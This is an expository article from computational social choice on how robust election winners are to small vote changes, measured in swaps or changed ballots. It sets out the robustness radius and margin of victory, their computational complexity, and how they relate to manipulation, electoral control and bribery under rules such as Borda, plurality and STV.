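# Robustness of Election Winners to Small Changes in Votes, and Its Relation to Manipulation, Control and Bribery

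## What does it mean for a winner to survive every nearby profile?

An election winner is robust to the extent that the same candidate would still have won if some of the votes had been slightly different. This matters because recorded votes only approximate what voters think. People may fill in ballots in a hurry, know little about many of the candidates, or have their ballots misread by a machine. These errors don't change the result when the winner's lead is wide, but they may decide it when the lead is thin. Thin leads are not that rare. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck et al., 2022) cites a Wikipedia list of 313 political elections decided by less than 0.1% of the voters.

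The robustness of election winners is a topic in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, and in its younger branch, computational social choice, which studies how much computation such tasks take. Researchers in both fields have mostly studied people who change elections on purpose, such as voters who misreport their preferences, organisers who add or remove candidates, and outsiders who pay for votes. Robustness concerns changes in the votes regardless of who makes them or why.

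### Ballots and voting rules

Take n voters and m candidates. Each voter hands in a ballot, normally a strict ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, and the list of all n ballots is the profile. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns the winner, or several winners if there is a tie. A resolute rule always returns exactly one winner, breaking ties if it has to. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, cover most of the rules that matter for robustness:

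- Under plurality, a candidate gets one point for each ballot that has them on top, and the candidate with the most points wins. The rest of the ranking has no effect.
- Under Borda, a first place is worth m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place.
- Under k-approval, each of the top k candidates on a ballot gets one point. With k = 1 this is plurality. With k = m − 1 its name is veto, since each voter in effect votes against one candidate.
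- A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. There may not be one. If three voters rank a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.
- Under Copeland, a candidate's score is the number of head-to-head votes they win minus the number they lose.
- Under maximin (also Simpson's rule), a candidate's score is their result in their worst head-to-head vote, and the highest score wins.
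- Instant-runoff voting, or STV, runs in rounds. Each round removes the candidate with the fewest first places, and that candidate's ballots pass to the next name on them. The last candidate left wins.
- Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest and locks each one in, skipping any that would contradict the results already locked. This produces a full ranking, and the candidate at the top wins.

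Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, but plurality, Borda and STV sometimes fail to. Under STV, a candidate whom every voter ranks second can be the Condorcet winner and still be eliminated in the first round because no voter ranks them first.

### Two ways to measure how near two profiles are

Two measures of how much profiles differ are in use. The vote distance, also called the Hamming distance, is the number of ballots on which two profiles differ, however much each ballot differs. The swap distance is the total number of adjacent swaps needed to turn one profile into the other. An adjacent swap exchanges two candidates who are next to each other on one ballot.

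The swap distance equals the number of pairs of candidates that the two versions of each ballot put in opposite order, added up over all ballots, so there is no need to search for the shortest series of swaps. A ballot with m candidates has m(m−1)/2 pairs, so this is the largest possible distance between two versions of it, reached when one is the reverse of the other. With six candidates the maximum is 15, and moving a candidate from last place to first takes 5 swaps.

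*On Swap-Distance Geometry of Voting Rules* (Obraztsova, Elkind and colleagues, 2013) represents profiles as a graph, with one point for every possible profile and a line between any two that differ by a single adjacent swap. The graph has (m!)ⁿ points, each with (m−1)n neighbours, and the swap distance between two profiles is the length of the shortest path between them. If each candidate has a colour, a voting rule colours each profile by its winner, using several colours if there is a tie. Around a robust winner, every profile within some number of steps has that winner's colour and no other.

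Obraztsova and colleagues proved that, for all the rules they examined, the profiles in which a given candidate wins form one connected region. These rules include Copeland, maximin, STV and every scoring rule (a rule that, like Borda, gives fixed points for each position). But under Borda, Copeland and maximin, some pairs of profiles have the same sole winner even though every shortest path between them passes through profiles in which that candidate loses.

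The two distances suit different kinds of error. Vote distance suits ballots that somebody altered or a machine misread, because after a software fault the recorded ballot may look nothing like the real one. Such faults motivated *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012), which cites reports of voting-machine problems from at least thirty US states by 2007. Election officials can check for these faults by comparing a random sample of electronic votes with paper records, and the more ballots it would take to change the winner, the fewer they need to check.

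Swap distance suits a voter who is unsure how to order two similar candidates. In *On the Robustness of Winners*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) imagine a university department that picks a new professor by Borda. Some members later wonder whether others misranked a few of the applicants, since a voter who saw two of them as much alike could have ordered them either way on impulse. In *On Elections with Robust Winners*, Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind (2013) add slips of the pen, which are also more likely to swap adjacent candidates than to reverse a whole ballot. Shiryaev and colleagues say that each measure has its own range of uses, and do not claim that swap distance is better in general.

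Swap distance counts a swap at the top of a ballot the same as one at the bottom, although voters probably take more care over their first choice than their ninth. Both measures also compare profiles with the same voters and candidates, so neither covers a voter who never cast a ballot.

### Robust winners, the radius and the margin

A candidate c is robust up to δ swaps if c is the only winner in every profile at swap distance δ or less from the one cast. This standard is strict because a loss or tie in just one of those profiles is enough to fail it, however unlikely the errors that would produce that profile.

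The word "only" means that a tie counts as a loss for c, which is the unique-winner convention. The alternative is to count c as a winner whenever c is among those tied. In *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012), for example, an attack on a candidate succeeds only if the candidate drops out of the set of winners altogether. The two conventions are equivalent for a resolute rule, which always elects a single winner. However, Brandt and colleagues give a result of the economist Hervé Moulin that if some whole number from 2 up to m divides the number of voters, ties must sometimes occur under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below some particular rival.

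The robustness radius is the smallest number of adjacent swaps that can stop c from being the unique winner. A candidate with radius r therefore survives any r − 1 swaps, and a candidate who is not the unique winner to begin with has radius 0. Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind use this definition in the body of their paper, but their abstract defines the radius as the largest number of errors that leaves the outcome unchanged, which is one less. A winner who survives any 4 swaps but not every set of 5 has radius 5 by the body's definition and 4 by the abstract's. The later definitions in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) and *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) also count the changes needed to alter the result, and "radius" has that meaning from here on.

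The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that must be changed, in any way, to alter the election result. Xia's formal definition requires the set of winners to change. If c is the sole winner, this happens exactly when c stops being the sole winner, so the margin and the radius measure the same thing in different units. If the original election is already tied, the radius is 0, but the margin is at least 1 because the set of winners can't change until a ballot does.

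How far apart can the two numbers be? Suppose c is the unique winner, let k be the number of ballots and r the number of swaps needed to end that, and let there be m candidates. Then

k ≤ r ≤ k · m(m−1)/2.

For the left half, suppose r swaps unseat c. Each swap changes one ballot, so changing at most r ballots also unseats c. For the right half, suppose changing k ballots unseats c. Any change to a ballot takes at most m(m−1)/2 adjacent swaps, one for each pair of candidates in the wrong order, so at most k · m(m−1)/2 swaps are needed to unseat c. Both halves hold for any voting rule.

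Particular voting rules can force the radius and the margin much closer together. Under plurality, the margin is half the winner's lead, rounded up. One swap is enough to move the winner off the top of a ballot, which takes away one point, so g well-placed swaps can erase a lead of g points. The radius is therefore at most twice the margin.

This somewhat weakens an example that Boehmer and colleagues (2022) use to show that the margin is too coarse. They compare two plurality elections in which a beats b by 50 votes to 49. In the first, a's supporters all rank b second, so b wins if one of them swaps a and b. In the second, a's supporters all rank b last, so one of them could make b the winner only by moving b from the bottom of the ballot to the top. The elections differ greatly in how much a single voter must change, but only slightly in the total number of swaps needed for b to win. If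 two of a's supporters in the second election each swap a with the next candidate on their ballot, a falls to 48 and b wins with 49. One such swap produces a tie at 49, so a's radius is 1 in both elections.

Under Borda, a winner's margin can be much smaller than its radius. Suppose two voters both put a first and rank the other candidates in exactly opposite orders. Then a has 2(m−1) points and everyone else has m − 2, a lead of m. If one voter moves a to the bottom and puts the other voter's last choice on top, those two candidates tie with m − 1 points each. Reaching a tie by swaps takes m − 1 of them. A swap closes a's lead over a given rival by at most one point, unless it exchanges a with that rival directly, which closes it by two, and exchanging them directly on both ballots takes m swaps. With a hundred candidates, this winner has a margin of 1 ballot and a radius of 99 swaps.

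### A small example

Three voters rank six candidates, b, c, d, e, f and w, under the Borda rule. Each row of the table shows one ballot and the points for each position.

| | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 1 | b | w | c | d | e | f |
| Ballot 2 | w | b | f | e | d | c |
| Ballot 3 | w | f | e | b | d | c |

The scores are w 14, b 11, f 7, e 6, d 4 and c 3, so w wins by 3 points.

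w is robust to one swap. An adjacent swap takes one point from a candidate and gives it to the candidate ranked just below. This changes the gap between two candidates by 2 if the swap exchanges them, by 1 if it moves only one of them, and otherwise not at all. Since w leads everyone by at least 3 points, w still leads by at least 1 point after any single swap. In the graph of profiles, this profile has 15 neighbours, five for each ballot, and w wins in all of them. The most damaging swap exchanges w and b on ballot 2, which leaves w with 13 points and b with 12.

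The same swap makes w lose under most other rules. It puts b on top of two of the three ballots, so b wins under plurality and STV. It also makes b the Condorcet winner, ahead of every rival on at least two ballots, so b wins under Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs too. On these three ballots, w has a radius of 1 under all five of these rules and at least 2 under Borda, so the radius depends on the rule as well as the profile.

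The margin of victory under Borda is 1, because changing ballot 2 to b, f, e, d, c, w lowers w to 9 points and raises b to 12. This change takes five adjacent swaps, so the radius is from 2 to 5, and a fast algorithm for Borda can find the exact value. The first voter, who prefers b to w, could also get b elected by misreporting, which is manipulation and has its own theory.

### What a computer can check

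Fifteen neighbours are few enough to check by hand. But the same six candidates and 20 voters allow 720²⁰ possible profiles, about 10⁵⁷, which is too many for any computer to list. Complexity theory provides the vocabulary for saying whether there is a shortcut that avoids listing them all.

The theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions. A question is in P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Polynomial time is the usual standard for what a computer can do in practice. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Brandt and colleagues use the example of whether a network of one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is quick. A question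 is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. "Is there no such round trip?" is in coNP, because one round trip proves that the answer is no.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also in NP. Whether NP contains any problem outside P was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Most computer scientists believe that it does, and they treat NP-hardness as strong evidence that a problem has no fast general algorithm. An NP-hard problem can still be fixed-parameter tractable, which means that an algorithm solves it fast whenever one named quantity, such as the number of candidates, is small.

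Given a profile, a candidate c and a number δ, the problem is to decide whether c is the unique winner in every profile at swap distance δ or less. If the answer is no, then c loses or ties in some profile within δ swaps, and that profile is a proof. It is no longer than the original, since it has the same number of ballots of the same length. A checker counts the pairs of candidates that corresponding ballots rank in opposite order, confirms that the total is at most δ, and runs the voting rule. This takes polynomial time if the voting rule does, so the problem is in coNP. The same holds for vote distance, where the checker counts differing ballots instead.

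A "yes" has no such obvious proof, because showing that c wins in a million nearby profiles leaves open what happens in the others. But membership in coNP is only an upper bound on the question's difficulty. For some rules, an efficient algorithm can check all the nearby profiles at once, so the question is in P. An algorithm that answers the question for each δ can also be used to find the radius, by trying δ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer changes. At most n·m(m−1)/2 values of δ need checking, because no two profiles are more than that many swaps apart.

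The condition that the rule itself must be fast does not always hold. STV can run into ties over which candidate to remove, and ranked pairs over which majority to lock in next. If a candidate counts as a winner whenever some way of breaking those ties elects them, deciding whether a given candidate wins is NP-complete, even before any ballots change. Xia avoids this by fixing the tie-breaking order in advance, which makes the winner under both rules easy to compute.

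## How do manipulation, control and bribery differ from robustness?

Robustness concerns whether small changes in votes change the winner, regardless of who makes them or why. The older problems of manipulation, control and bribery each involve someone who wants a different result. *Skating System Unveiled* (2025), a paper about ballroom dancing tournaments, describes manipulation as an attack by the voters themselves, control as one by whoever runs the election, and bribery as one by an outsider. Bribery is almost the same problem as robustness. Control has a counterpart in robustness when the organiser changes who votes, but not when the organiser changes who stands. A successful manipulation shows that changing a few ballots can defeat the winner, but the absence of one does not show that the winner is robust.

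### Manipulation

A voter manipulates an election when misreporting their preferences gets them a winner they prefer to the one their honest ballot would have produced. When a coalition manipulates, every member must prefer the new winner. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm's *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* gives the example of a voter who prefers Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush. If Nader has no chance and the race between Gore and Bush is close, this voter does better by ranking Gore first. A theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that under every resolute, non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners, some voter can manipulate some election.

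*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) formulated manipulation as the computational problem of deciding whether a voter who knows everyone else's ballots can submit a ranking that makes a given candidate c win. The problem does not include the voter's true preferences, so to find out whether the voter can gain, one solves it once for each candidate the voter prefers to the current winner.

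They also gave a simple procedure, greedy manipulation, that solves the problem for many rules. The voter ranks c first, then fills each lower position in turn with any remaining candidate who can be placed there without overtaking c. If no remaining candidate can be placed at some position, no ranking makes c win.

The three-voter Borda election from earlier illustrates this. Ballot 1 was b, w, c, d, e, f, and w won with 14 points to b's 11. Without ballot 1, w has 10 points, f 7, b 6, e 5, d 2 and c 0. The first voter, who prefers b to w, ranks b first, which brings b to 11. Second place is worth 4 points, which would put w ahead of b with 14 but brings c only to 4, so the voter ranks c second. Then d, e and f can follow, finishing with 5, 7 and 8 points, and w goes last with 10. The ballot b, c, d, e, f, w therefore elects b by 11 points to 10, so the manipulation succeeds.

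The greedy manipulation algorithm is correct whenever a candidate's score depends only on the set of candidates the ballot ranks below them, and never falls as that set grows. Placing a candidate who cannot beat the preferred one early on the ballot is then safe, because it moves the remaining candidates down, where they cannot score higher. Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland meet this condition.

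### Control

In control, everybody votes honestly and nobody's preferences change, but the person running the election, called the chair, changes who takes part. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; in print 1992) introduced the computational version. The chair can add candidates from a list of possible spoilers, or delete candidates in the hope that their supporters rally to the chair's favourite. The chair can also register new voters, remove existing ones, or split either the candidates or the voters into groups that hold a preliminary election before the final one.

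*A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control* (Neveling, 2021) gives real examples of control, such as laws that stop people with criminal convictions from voting. Another example is gerrymandering, the drawing of district borders to weaken one group's votes. It is named after Elbridge Gerry, a governor of Massachusetts who created a salamander-shaped district in 1812.

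In the original problem, called constructive control, the chair wants a favourite to become the unique winner. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) studied the destructive version, in which the chair wants to keep a particular candidate from being the unique winner. The chair may not delete that candidate, since that would make the task trivial. One of the paper's everyday examples of control is a lecturer who hands out course evaluation forms on a day when the unhappy students are away.

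Both papers assume that the chair knows every voter's preferences. Bartholdi and colleagues don't claim that this is realistic, while Hemaspaandra and colleagues find it natural in many settings, such as a university department where long discussions have made everybody's position known. The assumption favors the chair, so if control is hard even then, it is also hard for a chair who knows less.

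### Bribery

In bribery, an outsider gets voters to change their ballots. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2009), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, ask whether an outsider can make a given candidate p a winner by choosing at most k ballots and rewriting them in any way. In another version, each voter has a price and the outsider has a budget. Bribery resembles manipulation in that ballots change, and control in that somebody chooses which voters to act on. Bribed voters vote as the outsider tells them to, whatever they think of the result.

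*Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) makes the price of a bribe depend on how much the ballot changes. The briber pays for each swap of adjacent candidates, and every swap on every ballot can have its own price. Swaps near the top of a ballot can therefore cost more than swaps near the bottom, whereas swap distance counts all swaps equally.

### The problems side by side

| | Who acts | What changes | How much may change | Aim | Must those whose ballots change gain? |
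|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, in swaps | Anyone, or chance | Any ballots | Up to δ adjacent swaps in total | The same winner after every possible change | No |
| Robustness, in ballots | Anyone, or chance | Any ballots | Up to k ballots, each in any way | The same winner after every possible change | No |
| Manipulation | A particular voter or coalition | Their own ballots | Anything on those ballots | A winner they all prefer | Yes |
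| Control of voters | The organiser | Who votes | Some voters added or deleted, or a split into groups | Elect or stop a given candidate | No ballot changes |
| Control of candidates | The organiser | Who stands | Some candidates added or deleted, or a split into groups | Elect or stop a given candidate | No ballot changes |
| Bribery | An outsider | Ballots of the outsider's choice | Up to k ballots, or a budget | Elect or stop a given candidate | No |
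| Swap bribery | An outsider | Ballots of the outsider's choice | A budget, with a price per adjacent swap | Elect or stop a given candidate | No |

An attack succeeds if a suitable change exists, whereas a winner is robust if no such change exists. The attack problems are therefore in NP and the robustness problems in coNP, as long as the winner can be computed in polynomial time.

### Where they are the same problem

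Suppose c is the only winner, and a briber pays one unit for each ballot changed. With k units, the briber can reach exactly the profiles that differ from the original in at most k ballots. Destructive bribery succeeds if c is no longer the only winner in at least one of them, which is what it means for c not to be robust to k changed ballots. The smallest budget that works is the margin of victory.

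Xia states this equivalence for rules that always elect a single winner, and also points out that hardness is desirable in one problem and undesirable in the other. Hardness helps protect against bribery, since a briber may not be able to work out whom to pay. But election officials need the margin to be easy to compute so that they can decide how many ballots to audit. Officials also have all the recorded votes, whereas a briber usually knows only some.

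The same argument works for swaps. If each adjacent swap costs one unit, a briber with budget r can reach exactly the profiles within swap distance r, so the robustness radius is the smallest budget with which destructive swap bribery succeeds. Elkind and colleagues had considered only a briber who wants to elect somebody, and Shiryaev and colleagues defined the destructive version in order to study robustness. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, which studies elected committees, also describes swap bribery as very similar to the problem of finding the radius.

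Counting swaps is much older than either problem. In 1876 Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) described a voting rule that elects the candidate who needs the fewest adjacent swaps to become the Condorcet winner. A briber who wanted to create a Condorcet winner with as few swaps as possible would choose the same candidate. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest a variant that counts rewritten ballots instead of swaps. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) explains its measure with an equivalent from sport, the number of games somebody would have to rig for a competitor to win the tournament.

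### Changes in turnout and changes in the field

Control of voters covers changes in turnout, which neither distance does. A chair who can delete up to K voters fails to stop c exactly when c would still be the sole winner no matter which K or fewer voters stayed at home. In the three-voter example, w remains the sole winner after any single swap, but ties with b on 9 points if the third voter is absent.

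Adding voters is slightly different, because the chair can only choose from a known list of people who have not yet registered. If the list contains K voters with each possible ranking, it does not restrict the chair, and the problem is to decide whether K additional voters could have prevented c from being the sole winner.

One changed ballot has the same effect as one voter leaving and another arriving. A winner who survives every combination of k departures and k arrivals therefore also survives any k changed ballots. Under plurality, a winner with a 10-vote lead ends up tied if 10 supporters stay home, or if 5 of them vote for the runner-up instead.

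Control of candidates has no counterpart among the robustness problems, because it leaves each voter's ordering of the remaining candidates unchanged. A winner who is very safe against changed votes can still be very vulnerable to a change in the set of candidates. Suppose that under plurality 400 voters rank a first, 300 rank b first, and 300 rank c first and b second. At least 50 ballots have to change before a is no longer the only winner, but if c drops out, b beats a by 600 votes to 400.

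An election can also be sensitive to small changes in votes but robust to deleting candidates. Suppose five voters rank a, b, c and four rank b, c, a. Then a beats both rivals by 5 votes to 4 and is the Condorcet winner. If one of the five voters swaps a and b, b becomes the Condorcet winner instead. But deleting rivals cannot make a lose, because a still beats anyone left. An election may therefore score well on a measure of robustness to changes in votes and badly on a measure of robustness to changes in the list of candidates, or the reverse.

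### What manipulation reveals about the margin

Under a resolute rule, a coalition can manipulate an election only if it has at least as many voters as the margin of victory. If B voters can manipulate, their misreports change the winner and alter at most B ballots, so the margin is at most B.

The margin of victory is also useful after the election, when nobody knows which ballots were honest. If at most B voters misreported, the honest profile differs from the recorded one in at most B votes. So if the recorded winner has a margin above B, the same candidate would have won had everybody been honest.

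A large enough radius also rules out manipulation, but this guarantee is weaker than the one the margin gives. With m candidates, the radius is at most m(m−1)/2 times the margin, so B voters cannot manipulate the election if the radius is above B · m(m−1)/2. With six candidates, a single voter cannot manipulate if the radius is above 15.

A small margin does not imply that a small coalition can manipulate the election, because the people who would have to change their votes may have no reason to. Xia notes that work on the smallest manipulating coalition uses nearly the same definition as the margin, but also requires everyone who changes their vote to prefer the new winner. For example, in a two-candidate election with five votes for a and four for b, one of a's supporters could elect b with a single swap, so the margin and the radius are both 1. But no coalition of any size can manipulate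 this election, because a's supporters already have the winner they want and b's supporters are already voting for b.

Manipulability by one voter and robustness to one swap are therefore independent. In the 5 to 4 election, a single swap can change the winner, but no voter can manipulate the result. In the three-voter Borda election, no single swap changes the winner, but the first voter can make b win by voting dishonestly. The dishonest ballot is four swaps away from the honest one, because w has to move from second place to last.

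Manipulation can still help compute the margin when the number of changed ballots is small. Faliszewski and colleagues show that one can solve a bribery problem with at most k bribes by treating each possible set of k voters in turn as a manipulating coalition. With 100 voters and k = 3, there are 161,700 sets, few enough for a computer to check. There are too many sets to check when k is large, but for k = 1 this gives a fast algorithm for plurality, Borda and any other rule for which a single voter's manipulation is easy to compute.

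### Frugal bribery

*Frugal Bribery in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2016) studies a case between bribery and manipulation. The briber wants to elect p and approaches only voters who prefer p to the current winner, whose votes are called vulnerable. For example, suppose a is winning and a voter ranks c, d, b, a. If the briber can truthfully promise that changing this ballot to d, b, c, a would make d win, the voter has good reason to agree, since d is their second choice and a is their last. A small party with little money might campaign this way.

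In the basic problem, the briber can change any number of vulnerable votes for free. In the priced problem, each vulnerable vote has a price and the briber has a budget, so the problem is ordinary bribery with an infinite price on every other vote. If every vulnerable vote costs one unit, the smallest budget that elects some rival of the current winner is the size of the smallest manipulating coalition. If the briber may buy any vote at that price, the smallest budget that changes the result is the margin of victory. The two numbers differ only because the margin of victory also allows changes to the votes of people who would be acting against their own wishes.

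In the three-voter example, only the first voter is vulnerable, since the other two rank w first. An ordinary briber could elect b by rewriting the second ballot, but a frugal briber could not, because that voter prefers w. In the 5 to 4 election, the four vulnerable voters already rank b first, so a frugal briber cannot make b win, while an ordinary briber can do so by changing one vote.

Dey and colleagues proved that the basic problem is in P for k-approval and for plurality with runoff, where the top two candidates under plurality face each other in a majority vote, but NP-complete for Borda. The priced problem is in P for plurality and veto, and NP-complete for Borda, maximin, Copeland and STV. For Borda it remains NP-complete even if every vulnerable vote costs 1 and the budget is 2. Restricting the briber to willing voters therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general.

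### How hard manipulation is

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that computational difficulty might protect elections, since voters can't use a manipulation they can't find. Researchers have since classified voting rules by how hard it is to compute a manipulation. In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists and "hard" means NP-complete. In the columns on weighted coalitions, some ballots count several times, as shareholders' votes do.

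| Rule | One voter elects c | Coalition of equal voters elects c | Weighted coalition elects c | Weighted coalition stops c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Borda | easy | hard from 2 voters | hard from 3 candidates | easy |
| Maximin | easy | hard from 2 voters | hard from 4 candidates | easy |
| STV | hard | hard | hard from 3 candidates | hard from 3 candidates |

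The results on weighted coalitions come from Conitzer and colleagues and from earlier work by Conitzer and Sandholm. The hardness results for equally weighted voters hold only if the number of candidates can grow. With six candidates, for example, a single voter has only 720 possible ballots and can try them all.

John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the result on a single voter under STV in 1991. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had already found that a rule used in chess tournaments is hard to manipulate. The rule is a version of Copeland that breaks ties in favor of the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Greedy manipulation fails here because a voter who helps c beat one more rival raises both c's own score and the tie-break score of every candidate who has beaten c.

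Borda was one of the last common voting rules for which the complexity of manipulation was settled. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proved that manipulating Borda is NP-complete for two manipulators, although it is easy for one. Nadja Betzler, Rolf Niedermeier and Gerhard Woeginger published a hardness proof in the same year. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) later examined how few honest ballots are enough for the problem to remain hard, with two manipulators against two other voters, one of them with extra weight.

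Two manipulators have a harder task than one because they must coordinate their ballots. Davies and colleagues illustrate this with four candidates, p, q, r and x, and two honest ballots, r > p > q > x and q > r > p > x. These ballots give r 5 points, q 4, p 3 and x 0. The manipulators want to elect x, and a tie is enough. If the first votes x > p > q > r, which is the best reply to the current scores, p, q and r all have 5 points and x has 3. The second can then raise x to 6, but must also give 2 points to another candidate, which ends up with 7. If they instead vote x > q > p > r and x > p > r > q, all four candidates finish with 6.

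In general, each rival can take only a certain number of points from the two ballots together before overtaking x, so the manipulators need two rankings whose combined points stay within all of these limits. Davies and colleagues showed that this includes a known NP-complete problem, that of finding two orderings of the numbers 1 to n that add up, place by place, to a given list.

Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. Davies and colleagues also tested quick methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest coalition. Their best method found it about 99% of the time, both on 32,502 elections with random ballots and on 31,529 elections in which voters tended to agree. They conclude that complexity may be only a weak barrier against manipulation under Borda.

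### How hard control and bribery are

The best comparison for control covers plurality, approval voting and the Condorcet rule. Under approval voting, voters approve of as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The Condorcet rule here elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise nobody. "Impossible" means that the chair cannot succeed in this way in any election.

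| | Plurality: elect | Plurality: stop | Condorcet: elect | Condorcet: stop | Approval: elect | Approval: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | hard | hard | impossible | easy | impossible | easy |
| Deleting candidates | hard | hard | easy | impossible | easy | impossible |
| Adding voters | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard | easy |
| Deleting voters | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard | easy |

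Bartholdi and colleagues explain why control works differently under plurality and the Condorcet rule. Under plurality, each voter adds one vote to one candidate, so control by changing the voters only requires counting, whereas the effect of adding a candidate depends on which others are standing. Under the Condorcet rule, the head-to-head result between two candidates does not depend on who else stands, but each voter affects every head-to-head result, and the effects of several voters partly cancel out.

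The entries for stopping a candidate by adding or deleting voters correspond to robustness. These problems are easy for all three rules, so a computer can quickly find how large a change in turnout the winner would have survived. To stop a Condorcet winner, for example, you only need to stop them beating one rival, so an algorithm can count how many extra or missing voters each rival would need.

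Bribery is easy under plurality if every vote has the same weight and price. The briber moves ballots one at a time from a current winner to p until p is among the winners. Bribery remains easy if votes differ only in price or only in weight, but it becomes NP-complete if they differ in both, even with two candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this with an election in which each voter's price equals their weight and the briber can afford exactly half the total. Making p win then requires bribing a group of voters whose weights add up to exactly half, and finding such a group is a well-known NP-complete problem.

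Under approval voting, bribery is NP-complete even when all votes are equal. In the proof, p has 3t rivals who are each slightly ahead, and the briber can change t ballots. Each useful ballot approves of exactly three rivals. To bring every rival down by one approval, the briber needs t ballots that together approve of each rival exactly once, and deciding whether such ballots exist is again a known NP-complete problem. The problem is easy if the briber pays for each approval added or removed, rather than for whole ballots. As with swaps and whole ballots under ranked voting, the unit used to count changes can matter a good deal.

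Xia proved that bribery to elect a candidate is NP-complete for Copeland and maximin as well. For STV and ranked pairs it is NP-complete even if the briber can change only one ballot.

### Why stopping a candidate can be easier than electing one

Most of the hardness results above concern electing a candidate, while robustness concerns stopping one. Algorithms transfer only from electing to stopping. Under a rule that always elects at least one candidate, c stops being the sole winner exactly when some rival is among the winners. Running an algorithm that decides whether a given candidate can become a winner, ties included, for each of the m − 1 rivals therefore decides whether c can be stopped. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that this makes stopping a candidate never much harder than electing one, if ties count as winning.

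But stopping c may be much easier than electing p. To elect p, an attacker has to keep every rival at or below p's score, and a change that lowers one rival's score may raise another's. To stop c, the attacker needs only one rival to catch up, and it doesn't matter if others do better. The approval voting proof was difficult because the attacker had to bring down 3t rivals at once. With only c and one chosen rival to consider, the attacker can start with the ballots that approve of c and not the rival. Xia showed that the margin under approval voting can be computed in polynomial time, although electing a candidate by bribery is NP-complete.

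Weighted coalitions under Borda are another example. To help a rival x overtake c, every member should rank x first and c last, since the order of the other candidates doesn't affect the gap between x and c. The coalition can try this for each x in turn, without the coordination that makes electing a particular candidate hard.

Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski (2016), in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery*, found the same contrast when the briber can only move one candidate up or down. Electing a candidate by moving them up is NP-hard for Borda and maximin, but stopping a candidate by moving them down is in P for both. In one of their Borda examples, d leads a by 9 points to 6, and moving d down two places on one ballot ties them at 7. Every downward move consists of adjacent swaps, so at a price of one unit per place, the cheapest such attack costs at least as much as the robustness radius.

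The control table is consistent with this. Under the Condorcet rule, it lists electing a candidate by deleting others as easy and stopping one as impossible, but the impossible case is also easy to compute. Deleting candidates can never unseat a Condorcet winner, so an algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether it can is correct and fast.

Stopping a candidate from winning is also hard under some rules. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski proved that destructive shift bribery, in which a briber with a limited budget pays to move a candidate down ballots so that they don't win, is NP-hard for Copeland. Moving the candidate down one ballot can affect several head-to-head results, and reversing enough of them may require the right combination of ballots. Under STV, deciding whether a coalition of weighted voters can stop a candidate is NP-complete even with three candidates. Ranking that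 candidate last on every ballot isn't always the best plan, because it can change the order in which the others are eliminated and so help the candidate win.

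## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem imply about fragile winners?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the central result on manipulation, applies to resolute rules when voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, each in some profile. Every such rule either has a dictator, whose ballot alone determines the winner, or lets a single voter gain by misreporting their preferences in some profile. A rule that never lets a single voter gain this way is called strategy-proof.

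Gibbard derived the theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) from a more general one about procedures in which people may do something other than rank candidates. The general result is that, if chance plays no role, only trivial procedures guarantee every participant a best action that doesn't depend on what the others do. Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975).

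*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, also limits the theorem to resolute rules, at least three alternatives and unrestricted preferences. These conditions matter because, with two candidates, majority vote is strategy-proof and has no dictator. If the rule may use chance, one can draw a ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a voter whose ballot is drawn gets their favourite by naming them.

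*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) lists exactly which resolute rules are strategy-proof. Some elect one particular voter's favorite from a fixed set of candidates. If that set contains a single candidate, that candidate always wins. The others have exactly two possible winners, and moving a candidate up in a vote never makes that candidate lose.

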